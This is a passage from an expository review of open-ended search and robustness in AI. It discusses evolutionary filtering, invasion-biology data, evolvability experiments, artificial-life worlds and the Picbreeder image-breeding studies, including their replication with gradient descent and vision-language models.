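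Most evolutionary algorithms do not meet these conditions either, because their populations soon converge. Lehman and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't recommending evolutionary algorithms over other kinds of machine learning.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) largely agree with the argument. They describe adaptation as driven by both optimisation, which handles known unknowns, and open-ended search for novelty, which handles unknown unknowns. They think neither is enough without the other. However, they deny that evolution can fully explain what an agent is, because evolution needs things that already copy themselves with variation, and the origin of those things also needs an explanation. Their contribution is conceptual, so it supports the idea but does not test it.

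### A worked example of the filter

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each with a different control program. Ten of them slow down whenever anything looks unfamiliar. A series of unforeseen shocks then hits the fleet. A cautious robot survives each shock with probability 0.9 and any other robot with probability 0.3. The company doesn't replace lost robots. The table shows the average result.

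| Shocks so far | Cautious robots | Other robots | Cautious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 | 297 | 3% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 89.1 | 8% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 26.7 | 21% |
| 4 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 45% |
| 5 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 71% |

Each shock triples the ratio of cautious robots to others, because their survival rate of 0.9 is three times the others' 0.3. After five shocks, about six cautious robots and two others remain, and the cautious share of the fleet has risen from 1% to about 71%. Nobody had to know what the shocks would be, which trait would help or what the survival rates were. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to use odds, so it works even if Friedman was right that people can give odds to everything.

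The filter works only if caution helps robots survive the shocks. If every robot, cautious or not, survived each shock with probability 0.3, the expected share of cautious robots would stay at 1%. About two robots would be left, with only about a 2% chance that either was cautious.

The shocks must therefore have something in common, and future shocks must share it. If a flood favours waterproof robots and a fuel shortage favours efficient ones, surviving the flood does not prepare robots for the shortage. A shock can also reverse the trend. If thieves begin to target slow-moving robots and the survival rates swap, the share of cautious robots drops from 71% to 45% in a single round. Diversify-and-filter resembles ordinary training in this respect, since the surviving robots have in effect trained on five past events and will do well only if the sixth resembles them in some useful way. The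 difference is that the events arose in the world, so engineers did not have to imagine them.

Shocks must also come often enough to make up for the drawbacks that caution usually has in quiet times, such as slower deliveries. Suppose the company now copies its robots between shocks and makes 10% fewer copies of the cautious ones in each round. Eleven quiet rounds would then more than cancel the gain from one shock. A shock can select for caution only if it destroys some robots and spares others.

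Finally, some robots must have the trait before the shocks arrive. If each robot has a 1% chance of being cautious, a fleet of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing no cautious robots. An open-ended search could help by supplying useful traits that nobody would have thought to include, whereas random changes to one program would mostly produce slightly worse versions of it.

### Who survives, and at what cost

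The fleet in the example ends up with a much better mix of robots, but it loses 992 out of 1,000 along the way. A lineage can be robust even when its members are not. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution as a whole would probably survive full-scale nuclear war, but that doesn't mean any particular animal would. They define robustness as a property of an agent, and a passenger in a self-driving car needs that particular car to handle new situations. The persistence of a lineage therefore supports their claim only if it persisted because its members handled new situations well. Some lineages may persist simply because they are numerous and widespread.

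Selection can sometimes happen inside one individual. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of the immune system, which recombines pieces of DNA semi-randomly to make many different receptors, then selects the ones that recognise an invader. This lets the body learn to respond to substances that neither it nor any of its ancestors has met. Failures harm individual cells, and the person recovers. An agent might similarly generate many candidate responses to a strange situation and try them out in an internal simulation. But the immune system tests its receptors on the real invader, while the agent would be testing its responses on its own model of the world, which may be wrong in the respect that matters.

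Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, offer a different account of how people deal with novelty. They think people build new causal models on the spot and explore to find out which of their hypotheses is right. A driver who sees traffic lights on a trailer can reason that the lights are cargo because they are moving with the lorry, and she needs no population of drivers to work this out. Evolution presumably produced her ability to reason, so the two accounts are historically compatible. But if causal reasoning explains most of people's ability to deal with novelty, engineers might be able to build it in or train it directly, without an open-ended search.

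The filter relies on failures, which is a serious practical problem. No regulator would let a company put a thousand different driving policies on the road and wait for accidents to remove the bad ones. But Lehman and colleagues warn that if a company installs its best policy in every car, hundreds of cars might fail on the same day in the same rare weather. Varied policies would reduce that danger, but some cars would then run policies that the company knew to be worse on ordinary roads.

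Lehman and colleagues suggest moving the filter into training. Engineers could find many different solutions for ordinary conditions, then discard those that fail on unusual test cases written by people or language models. This takes no lives, but it again relies on anticipation, since the surviving solutions have only passed tests that a person or model devised. Another of their suggestions partly avoids this problem. Developers could train competing language models on text in the order people wrote it, so that real historical surprises would be new to the models and would filter them.

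Dietterich proposes learning from near misses, as organisations with very good safety records do. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian with the required two metres to spare, but only because the pedestrian jumped out of the way. The car's log shows no violation. A system that worked out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put would record a near-accident, and engineers could correct the policy before anyone was hurt. This lets the filter work with much less actual harm when the hazard is familiar. The method would work less well for a new kind of hazard, because the system has to recognise the harm it narrowly avoided.

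### What the argument claims for open-ended search

In their 2025 paper, Lehman and colleagues draw a broad comparison with evolution but make a narrower claim, proposing that open-ended search could generate diverse agents and a stream of new challenges without waiting for the real world to provide them. They mention POET, the original version of the program that invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers, because a new course may present a walker with something unforeseen.

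They concede that existing results fall well short of this, since most come from fairly short tasks within a fixed class of environment. The best-known systems also train their agents with standard reinforcement learning, so the agents inherit most of the weaknesses the paper criticises, even though an open-ended process chooses their tasks.

Lehman and colleagues believe that the search may have to invent new learning algorithms and network designs, as well as new tasks, for agents to handle new kinds of situation. They compare this with *AI-generating algorithms*, Jeff Clune's 2019 proposal to leave as much of an AI's design as possible to search, including its network structure, the way it learns and the environments it learns in. Animals have mechanisms for dealing with danger, such as a general fear of the unfamiliar. A child who touches a hot stove once will not do it again, whereas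 in reinforcement learning a single rare disaster among thousands of ordinary experiences can have little effect on what the agent learns. An open-ended search might discover comparable mechanisms for artificial agents. Such a search would be much more ambitious than adding new obstacle courses to an existing training method, and would probably need far more computation.

The analogy with nature also weakens once an agent leaves the search. The surprises animals face come largely from other evolving organisms, so evolution keeps producing new tests for the animals it shaped. A self-driving car that leaves its simulator meets surprises the simulator did not produce, from road builders, advertisers, children and the weather. A search that has invented ten thousand obstacle courses may prepare a walking agent well for another one, but the agent will cope with ice or an excited dog only if the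 habits it learned on the courses also help there.

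## Evidence from living evolution, simulated evolution and human invention

People have carried thousands of species to places where their ancestors never lived. These introductions are a rough, unplanned test of how well organisms cope outside the conditions in which they evolved.

### Species in new places

Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes in the late 1980s, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes. Lehman and colleagues consider this an amazing accomplishment by the standards of machine learning, but it is debatable how unfamiliar the lakes were. The mussels met new species there, but their success depended partly on what the lakes had in common with their home waters. Both are temperate and fresh, with plankton to eat and hard surfaces to cling to. The mussels have done badly in most of Lake Superior, where the water is cold and contains little calcium for their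 shells.

The mussels are also famous because they succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how an average species would fare. Ecologists long estimated this with a rule of thumb called the *tens rule*. It holds that about 10% of introduced species establish a self-sustaining population, and that about 10% of those become invasive, meaning that they spread widely or do harm. Only about 1% of introduced species would then become invasive. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) point out in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* that the original analysis covered small groups of plants in Great Britain and Australia.

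Broader counts have mostly given higher figures. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, combined 102 tests of the rule from 65 publications and found no support for it. The table shows their averages for each step, and the last column multiplies two steps together.

| | Share that gets through each step | Share that gets through two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 1% |
| Plants and invertebrates | 25% | about 6% |
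| Vertebrates | 50% | 25% |

Pfadenhauer and Bradley studied only the step from established to harmful, using a database of 9,501 established plants. On average, 17% of a country's established species and 25% of a continent's were harmful. In the best-documented places, the share ranged from 7.2% to 33.8%, so no single percentage applies everywhere.

### What the successes leave out

*Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that biologists usually don't know about the species introductions that failed. If forty species arrive in a port and four establish themselves, the success rate is 10%, but biologists who notice only two of the failures will record it as 67%.

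Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, avoided much of this problem by starting with a list of 7,866 ornamental plants that people had cultivated in Hawaii since 1840. Only 5.3% of them had begun to grow wild, but 31% of the 815 species that had been there for more than 80 years had done so. Some plants may need decades to escape from gardens, so a count taken too early would make them look less adaptable than they are. Early gardeners may also have preferred hardier plants.

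People also don't choose at random which species to move. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, found that about half of the introduced vertebrates got through each step of invasion, but that people had introduced only about 5% of each continent's native vertebrates to the other. Nobody knows how the other 95% would have done. Some might have failed at once because they need a particular food or kind of forest.

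The number of animals released matters too. *Invaders on the Wing*, a review of a book about bird introductions, describes wide agreement that larger releases are more likely to succeed, whereas earlier research had mostly failed to link success to the traits of the species. Similarly, insects and other organisms released to control weeds establish themselves 61% of the time, according to figures in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, partly because people release them in large numbers, and a population can count as a success even if most of its founders die.

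Some species seem to establish themselves in new places more readily than others. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* examined birds that people had brought to Taiwan. Species that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59% chance of establishing themselves there, compared with 23% for the rest. A general ability to cope with new places could explain this difference, but so could traders shipping the same popular birds everywhere in large numbers.

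Even with these problems, a success rate of 6% or 25% is impressive for organisms that nobody prepared for the move, but it is a rate for a whole collection of species. One evolved animal, picked at random and sent to a new continent, would probably fail. The figures therefore fit diversify-and-filter better than the hope that each agent will be robust. Establishing a population also takes several generations, during which the species can adapt.

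The invasion records also lack a comparison group, because every species in them came from the same open-ended process. They can show that evolved organisms are fairly robust, but even better counting would not show whether open-endedness made them so.

### Whether a varied past prepares a lineage

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, compared fixed and changing goals by evolving simulated logic circuits, each with four on-off inputs (x, y, w and z) and one on-off output. One goal was for the output to be on if exactly one of x and y was on, or if exactly one of w and z was. Some populations kept this goal for the whole run. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations over a total of 100,000 generations. For example, "exactly one of x and y is on" might become "x and y match". Every goal still had the same structure, with a condition on x and y, another on w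 and z, and a rule for combining them.

Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could switch to an earlier goal very quickly, often in a single generation and usually with only one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as long to reach a similar goal.

Parter and colleagues then tried goals that neither group had met. They mixed the two kinds of circuit in equal numbers and recorded whose descendants took over, so 50% would mean a varied past made no difference. Circuits with a varied past won about 75% of the time when the new goal combined old questions in a new way, and about 70% when one of the questions was new. The two groups won equally often when the goal was a random function without the shared structure. The results were weaker in a parallel experiment with simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold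 into particular shapes. Molecules with a varied past won 68% of the time on new combinations of old shapes, but had no significant advantage when one part of the shape was new.

A varied past helped as long as the future followed the same pattern. When the goals changed at random, the populations usually found no design that could adapt quickly to them. Once the goal stopped changing, even a slight preference for smaller circuits made the ability to adapt quickly decline within a few tens of generations.

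Lehman and colleagues attribute evolution's robustness to four conditions, one of which is continual diversification. This doesn't fit well with the finding that the populations with changing goals adapted quickly despite being genetically less diverse than the others. They adapted quickly because small changes to a single circuit design could produce useful variants, not because the population held many different designs.

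In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) asked when a varied past produces this kind of flexibility. They simulated a network of genes that controls how an embryo develops. The adult could be any of eight insect-like patterns, which combined features such as wings and antennae in different ways. During evolution, they rewarded the network for only three of the eight, one at a time. They then gave it random starting conditions and checked which patterns it tended to produce.

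The outcome depended on how fast the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network settled on one compromise pattern that matched none of the three targets. When it changed only every four million generations, the network learned the first target and nothing else. At speeds in between, the network learned all three and occasionally produced three patterns it had never been rewarded for. Its coverage of these unseen patterns improved for a while, then got worse as the network became more specialised in the three targets, which machine-learning researchers would recognise as overfitting.

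No speed of change was enough for the network to produce all eight patterns. It did so only when each connection between genes carried a penalty, which made evolution favour networks with few connections. If the penalty was too high, the network learned nothing useful. The five unseen patterns were new combinations of familiar features, and the penalty helped by removing links between features that just happened to appear together in the three targets. Engineers already use the same penalty when they train neural networks, so conventional training could presumably benefit in the same way without becoming open-ended. The simulation also tracked a single average genotype instead of competing lineages, so it had no diversity to filter.

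### Selecting lineages of bacteria

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made lineages of bacteria compete in a three-year experiment. They grew four groups of eight lineages of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in glass vials. The bacteria can mutate between a type that makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface and a type that doesn't. Each lineage had to mutate into the other type and then back again, with three or six days for each switch. If a lineage failed, it went extinct and a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it.

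One group died out. Two others evolved faulty DNA repair, which raised their mutation rates across the whole genome by 300 and 350 times. In the fourth, a sequence of seven DNA letters in one regulatory gene became prone to copying errors, and adding or removing a copy of the sequence switched the gene off or on. The mutation rate at that spot rose about 10,000-fold while the rate elsewhere stayed the same. Lineages in this group had been going extinct in 26% of the switches, but this fell to 10% for switches that used the new mechanism.

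Barnett and colleagues calculated that all four groups would have died out early if failed lineages had not been replaced. The experiment is the best direct support for the filter in the argument from evolution, because selection among lineages produced an ability that helped with later changes.

But the later changes were the same two over and over. What the bacteria had was closer to memory than foresight, although the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, where the work took place, titled its summary *Adaptation with foresight* (2025). Barnett and colleagues did test one altered condition, but it was a faster version of a familiar challenge, not a new kind. They took a strain with one extra copy of the sequence, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. The surviving lineages ended up with eight extra copies on average, which made them switch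 even faster.

Unexpectedly, switches that used the repeated sequence were also more than three times as likely to come with a further mutation, and some of these mutations helped the bacteria in other ways. Barnett and colleagues think several such switches in one genome could produce combinations that help in new situations, but they did not test this. They describe their selection regime as contrived and expect conditions this strict to be rare in nature, except perhaps among pathogens that must evade an immune system.

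Other experiments suggest that the filter isn't always necessary and that a changing environment isn't always enough. Nelson and Masel, in *Evolutionary Capacitance Emerges Spontaneously during Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, designed a simulation in which selection could not favour evolvability, and found that it still rose in a fluctuating environment, as a by-product. *The variability of evolvability* reports that changing environments raised evolvability in some simulations and not in others, depending on how genes translated into success. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, simulated organisms evolved so that mutations let them adapt quickly to environments they had met before.

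In all of these experiments, lineages got better at adapting over generations. None of the experiments tested whether an individual could handle an unfamiliar situation the first time it met one.

### Artificial worlds that stopped inventing

The artificial-life worlds of the 1990s bear on the other claim, that open-ended search is a general method of invention. In the best known, Thomas Ray's Tierra, short self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time in a simulated computer. Tierra does not score the programs, so they succeed only by leaving copies. Ray began with one hand-written program of 80 instructions. Parasites soon evolved that had only about 45 instructions and used their neighbours' copying code. Then hosts evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Ray had designed none of these strategies, and they differed in kind from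 that of the original program. But runs eventually stopped producing anything new or began to repeat themselves.

Researchers also used statistics to look for a levelling-off. In 1997 Mark Bedau and colleagues applied their measurements to Evita, a world similar to Tierra, and concluded that worlds of this type lacked the pattern of continuing innovation they saw in living things. Evita has no parasites and little interaction between its programs, so it may have produced less innovation than Tierra. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of the programs in Tierra and also found no growth.

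In Avida, another world of self-copying programs, experimenters can add rewards. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, gave programs extra processor time for performing any of nine logic operations. The hardest operation, which tests whether two numbers match digit by digit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations the experimenters rewarded only the hardest operation, and it never evolved. This is strong evidence that stepping stones matter, since rewarding the simpler operations made the hardest one reachable. But the experimenters chose all nine operations in advance, and a population that has mastered them earns no further reward for evolving new ones.

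It is hard to tell whether these worlds stopped because they lacked some essential ingredient or because they were small and ran for a short time. For comparison, Richard Lenski put *E. coli* into twelve flasks with the same simple diet in 1988, and the populations have been evolving ever since. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports continued improvement between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, although one population improved least and seemed to have stopped improving. The bacteria have mostly become better at growing on the same food, but after more than 31,000 generations one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in the flask all along and which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present.

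Someone who had stopped the experiment after 30,000 generations would have missed its most striking invention, so a plateau in an artificial world could also end if researchers waited longer. But although these bacteria inherited machinery from billions of years of evolution, they produced few inventions of this size in a flask where little else changed. A poor environment can apparently limit novelty even when the organisms are capable of much more.

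### Science, technology and art

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue that human invention is an open-ended process. They developed the argument after seeing people make unplanned discoveries on Picbreeder, a website for evolving images. In their view, the people who create the stepping stones to a great invention almost never have that invention in mind. Engineers developed vacuum tubes for purposes such as radio, and the tubes later made the first electronic computers possible. Magnetrons powered military radar before an engineer noticed that one had melted the chocolate in his pocket, which led to the microwave oven.

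These cases show that unplanned stepping stones exist, but Stanley and Lehman picked them because they ended well, just as people pick the zebra mussel. A fair count would also include devices that people developed out of curiosity and that led nowhere, and inventions that people reached by aiming at them, such as the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The radar engineers also had a definite goal, so the history of the microwave oven is compatible with a world in which nearly everyone pursues objectives and the useful surprises are side effects.

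*Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) used data on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents to examine whether the flow of new ideas is slowing down. Its measure, the *CD index*, is based on the idea that later papers should cite a paper without its references if it replaces earlier work, but should cite both if it builds on that work. Each later paper scores +1 if it cites only the new paper, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores.

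For example, suppose ten later papers are relevant. Six cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and two cite only the references. The index is then (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. Park and colleagues found that the average index for papers, measured over the five years after publication, fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. The average for patents fell similarly from 1980 to 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant, and the averages fell because there were far more of the less disruptive ones.

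Critics think much of the fall comes from the data. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) focuses on papers with no recorded references. No later paper can be recorded as citing the references of such a paper, so it gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Databases contain many old papers whose references are missing, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was. Holst and colleagues report that the decline largely disappears when these papers are left out. Park and colleagues have replied that a significant decline remains even with the data and exclusions their critics prefer.

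Another objection is that papers now cite more sources than they used to, so a later paper is more likely to cite one of them, which lowers the index. This could reduce the average even if new ideas were as original as ever. The size of the decline is therefore unsettled, and it would be unwise to use the original figure as evidence that science is running out of ideas.

The index also can't distinguish novelty in kind from novelty in degree. A more accurate way to measure a known quantity could replace every earlier method and score close to 1, while a new field whose papers carefully cite earlier work could score below 0. Patent classifications capture this distinction somewhat better. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) studied the technology codes that the American patent office assigns to patents, covering 1790 to 2010. New combinations of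 codes kept appearing at a steady rate relative to the number of patents, but the introduction of new codes slowed considerably. This suggests that recent invention mainly recombines existing kinds of technology. However, officials create the codes, and they may do so more slowly than engineers invent new kinds of technology.

Art has no comparable records. Critics can agree that film and jazz were new kinds of art when they appeared, but there is no accepted way to count such events or tell whether they have become rarer.

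People have kept inventing new kinds of things for thousands of years, far longer than any artificial world has kept producing them. That this will continue without end is an assumption that no historical record could prove. Over the same centuries, the human population grew enormously, and people acquired printing, universities, patents and computers. A program with a fixed amount of computation and a fixed set of tools would have no such growth to draw on.

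## Observation and replication of a search run by people: Picbreeder

The website Picbreeder recorded a search of the same general kind as the history of technology, but much smaller and, unlike that history, possible to rerun. From 2007 until about 2016, visitors bred images together without a shared goal, and the site stored the ancestry of the images they published. Researchers have since repeated the search, first using fixed targets instead of the visitors' taste, and then replacing the visitors with AI models.

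### How the website worked

A visitor saw 15 images, selected one or more and pressed a button. The program copied the selected images with small random changes, combining them if there were several, and showed 15 offspring. After any number of these rounds, or *generations*, the visitor could publish an image in a public gallery. Other visitors could *branch* from it, breeding from a copy while the original stayed in place. The gallery was an archive like the baker's notebook, and people decided what was worth adding to it.

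Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, describe branching as a remedy for two problems with earlier systems. A person who breeds images alone usually gets tired after 10 to 20 generations. If a crowd votes on each generation instead, people's preferences conflict and progress is slow. One such project got through only 25 generations in 14 months. On Picbreeder, each visitor could start where another had stopped, without having to agree with anyone. By August 2010 the gallery held over 7,500 images, and 88.1% of them were branches of earlier ones. The average published image was the product of about 151 generations in total, about 20 of them in its final session.

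The program generated each image from a small neural network, called a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), instead of storing its pixels. The computer runs the network once for every pixel. The inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance d from the centre, and the outputs are its hue, saturation and brightness. Each neuron applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. For example, a neuron that computes e^(−x²) gives about 0.78 at both x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so anything later neurons build from it and y will look the same on the left and the right. A neuron that computes sin(10x) produces vertical stripes.

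The random changes came from NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an evolutionary algorithm that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. Most evolutionary methods for neural networks fix the structure in advance and change only the weights, the numbers attached to the connections. NEAT starts with tiny networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection, so the pictures can become more intricate over the generations. By 2010 the networks behind the published images had an average of about 50 neurons and 147 connections.

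The builders thus supplied much by hand, including a set of functions that favours symmetry and repetition, but these choices did not produce recognisable pictures by themselves. When Secretan and colleagues selected images at random for a similar number of generations, the results looked more orderly than random pixels but resembled nothing familiar. Recognisable pictures depended on the visitors' selections, and a few visitors made many of those selections. One person published over 2,500 images, about a third of the gallery, and the ten most active users published more than half of the top-rated images.

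### From a face to a car

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran et al., 2026) traces the ancestry of a picture of a car through the site's records. Its published ancestors include a face, then an eye, then a frog. The eye was a stepping stone to the car, and later visitors could build on it because someone had thought it worth publishing as an eye.

Stanley, who led the project, describes making a similar jump in *The Picbreeder Experiment*, a set of workshop slides. He wanted more alien faces, so he branched from one that another user had evolved. In some of the offspring the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels, so he bred a car instead. He points out that he would never have selected the face if he had been looking for a car, and that he wouldn't have evolved the face himself either.

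The best-known image on the site, a skull, took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, well before anything resembled a skull, and later images inherited it.

Stanley says that most of the top images have the same story and that the stepping stones almost never resemble the final product. He gives about half a dozen examples, including a penguin and a teapot, but no count. Secretan and colleagues found that most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated, so a gallery that kept only its most popular pictures would have lost many useful ones. But a top-rated image had 0.37 top-rated children on average, compared with 0.09 for images in general. Popularity was a rough but insufficient guide to which images would lead to other top-rated ones. The paper's statistics leave out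 the sessions that visitors abandoned, so they don't show how many failed attempts there were for each success, such as a car or skull.

### Evolving towards the images on purpose

If people found the skull without looking for it, could a program find it by looking? Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six grayscale images from the site and used each as a target. They kept the same type of network and the same version of NEAT, but replaced the visitor with a score for similarity to the target. The score compared the brightness of each of 128 × 128 pixels, along with the differences between neighbouring pixels. If c is the candidate's value for one of these features and t is the target's, then

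error = the average of 1 − e^(−5|c − t|) over all features

score = 1 − error²

A perfect copy scores 1. Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if it scored above 0.75, which they equate with an average difference of 5.75% between the features. They did 20 runs for each target, with a population of 150 (the website used 15) and up to 30,000 generations per run.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original | Average connections in successful copies |
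|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (a plain random pattern) | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none |

The algorithm could produce these images, because it had already done so. The score could also guide evolution to the simplest target when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure and let evolution adjust only the five weights. Under those conditions, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

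Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target. In the original lineage of the eye, the images from the first seven generations or so look nothing like an eye, and a program that rewards similarity would discard them. A more accurate measure of similarity would make this worse, because it would penalise those early images more heavily. The one successful run for the eye took 4,840 generations, and its intermediate images did look like eyes. The successful copies were also needlessly complicated. Woolley and Stanley think that a similarity score rewards small local repairs, each of which adds structure, so the network becomes a patchwork.

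Comparing 74 generations with 30,000 makes the experiment look more one-sided than it was. The skull's direct lineage involved about 1,100 images (74 generations of 15), while each automated run tested up to 4.5 million. But Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after people had found it. By about 2010, Picbreeder's users had bred images for over 140,000 generations, or roughly 2 million images, and the skull was one of the results that somebody happened to like. A second Picbreeder would probably not produce the same skull. Woolley and Stanley write that evolving it again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person.

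Neither kind of search was good at reaching a particular complex image, though Picbreeder repeatedly produced recognisable ones. Woolley and Stanley argue that researchers should judge evolutionary algorithms by the range of things they discover instead of by how reliably they reach one target. This is reasonable if the aim is invention in general, but it would not satisfy someone who needs a specific image.

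Later work also shows that searching for a target image can succeed. Earle and colleagues note that evolution reproduces the images better with quality diversity, which keeps the best artefact found of each of many kinds. Ordinary neural-network training does better still. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used *gradient descent*, which repeatedly shifts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. After 100,000 steps, it had reproduced an apple as well as the skull and the butterfly, neither of which evolution had reproduced in any of its 20 runs.

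Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train the sparse, irregular network that NEAT had evolved for the skull. It succeeded after Kumar and colleagues converted that network into a regular layered one with many more connections. It could also reproduce the images with a standard network whose neurons all used the same simple function.

The 2011 experiment therefore supports a much narrower claim, that an evolutionary algorithm can fail badly if it keeps only the images that look most like the target. It does not show that an image becomes unreachable once someone makes it a goal. But gradient descent needed a skull to copy, and the skull existed only because people had come across it while breeding other things.

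### Identical pictures from different networks

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in how the copy of the skull worked inside than in whether gradient descent could make it. A CPPN is unusually easy to inspect. Its inputs are the positions in a picture, so each neuron's output across all positions is also a picture that researchers can look at.

In the Picbreeder skull, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist through the later ones. The whole network has only 24 distinct patterns, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the gradient-descent copy, the two sides don't become symmetrical until the final layer. The neurons before it contain a jumble of patterns that add up to a skull.

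Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing the weights of the copies mostly distorted the pictures and broke their symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues say the copies have a *fractured entangled representation*. The network stores one fact, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several unconnected pieces (fractured), and features that should be independent affect each other (entangled). In the copy of the apple, for example, changing the apple's size also changed its stem. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each fact is stored once and separate facts stay separate. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a single objective tends to produce fractured entangled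 representations, possibly in large language models as well.

The copy might be well organised in a way that individual neurons don't reveal, because the same information can be spread over a group of neurons. To check this, Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer along the directions in which its activity varied most, and also changed many weights together in random directions. The copy looked slightly tidier in the first test, but the large difference between the two networks remained in both tests.

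### Whether the difference affects generalisation

A network with plenty of examples can do well by storing a separate rule for each region of its experience. Where examples are scarce, as in unforeseen situations, it has to extend what it learned elsewhere. A principle it has stored once can carry over to the new case, but if it has stored the principle as a collection of local rules, it may have no rule that applies.

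Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When they listed 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked for the total, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they listed 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They take this as a sign that the model had one way of adding up stationery and another for poultry. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They acknowledge that it may have acquired a single general method for adding, or may just have had enough practice to cover both cases. The hypothesis is difficult to test from behaviour because the model's answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

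The image networks give only weak support to the link. Kumar and colleagues present three of them in detail, all among Picbreeder's notable discoveries, although they cite an earlier study that found similar organisation to be common on the site. More importantly, the experiment did not test generalisation. Gradient descent trained the copy on every pixel of the picture, leaving none to test it on. Changing a weight shows how the picture depends on the network, but generalisation is about how an unchanged network responds to new inputs.

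The weight changes are closer to a test of evolvability, and the Picbreeder networks had an advantage in that test. NEAT's mutations also alter weights, and visitors saw 15 mutated offspring at a time. Visitors were more likely to keep breeding an image whose offspring looked good, so the search favoured networks that changed in pleasing ways. The copies' training did not reward this. A more direct test would train both skull networks on a new but related picture, such as a skull with its mouth open, and compare how quickly they learned it.

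It is also unclear which difference between the two procedures matters. The Picbreeder networks started small and grew, changed by mutation, passed through many other images on the way, and were selected by people who like symmetry. The copies differed in all these respects. Kumar and colleagues say that the importance of NEAT is not well understood. They suspect that the lack of a fixed objective matters more, because NEAT produced bloated networks when Woolley and Stanley gave it targets. This is a sensible inference, but the evidence comes almost entirely from the two simplest images, and a large network is not necessarily fractured.

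Conventional training might also produce better-organised networks without becoming open-ended. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on trillions of skulls might eventually represent their symmetry only once. They also list changes to the training method, such as penalties on complexity, as possible remedies. A penalty on connections had a similar effect in the gene-network simulation by Kouvaris and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper and say they aren't arguing that Picbreeder's search is superior.

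### Replacing the people with AI models

Picbreeder depended on human taste, so it could not show whether a program can run such a search alone. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with *vision-language models*, which take in images and text and reply in text. Most runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At the start of each session, the model saw 100 images from the archive, including popular, recent and randomly chosen ones. It branched from one or started from scratch, bred images for 20 generations and published one with a title. Other copies of the model rated the published images from 1 to 5. Each run of 2,000 sessions produced 2,000 images. Earle and colleagues repeated each experiment six times with different random seeds, and compared the results with records of 9,758 images that people had published on the original site.

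They also tried giving the models different personas. Another model wrote 1,000 short character descriptions, such as a weary soldier or someone searching for the yellow of a lemon rind, and each session began with one chosen at random.

Three of their measures deal with the contents of the archive:

- *Visual coverage* measures how widely the images spread. A neural network converts each image into a point, so that similar images lie close together. The program selects 100 of the points, each time adding the one farthest from those it already has. It then draws spheres of equal size around the 100 points and enlarges them until they contain every image. The score is the final radius.
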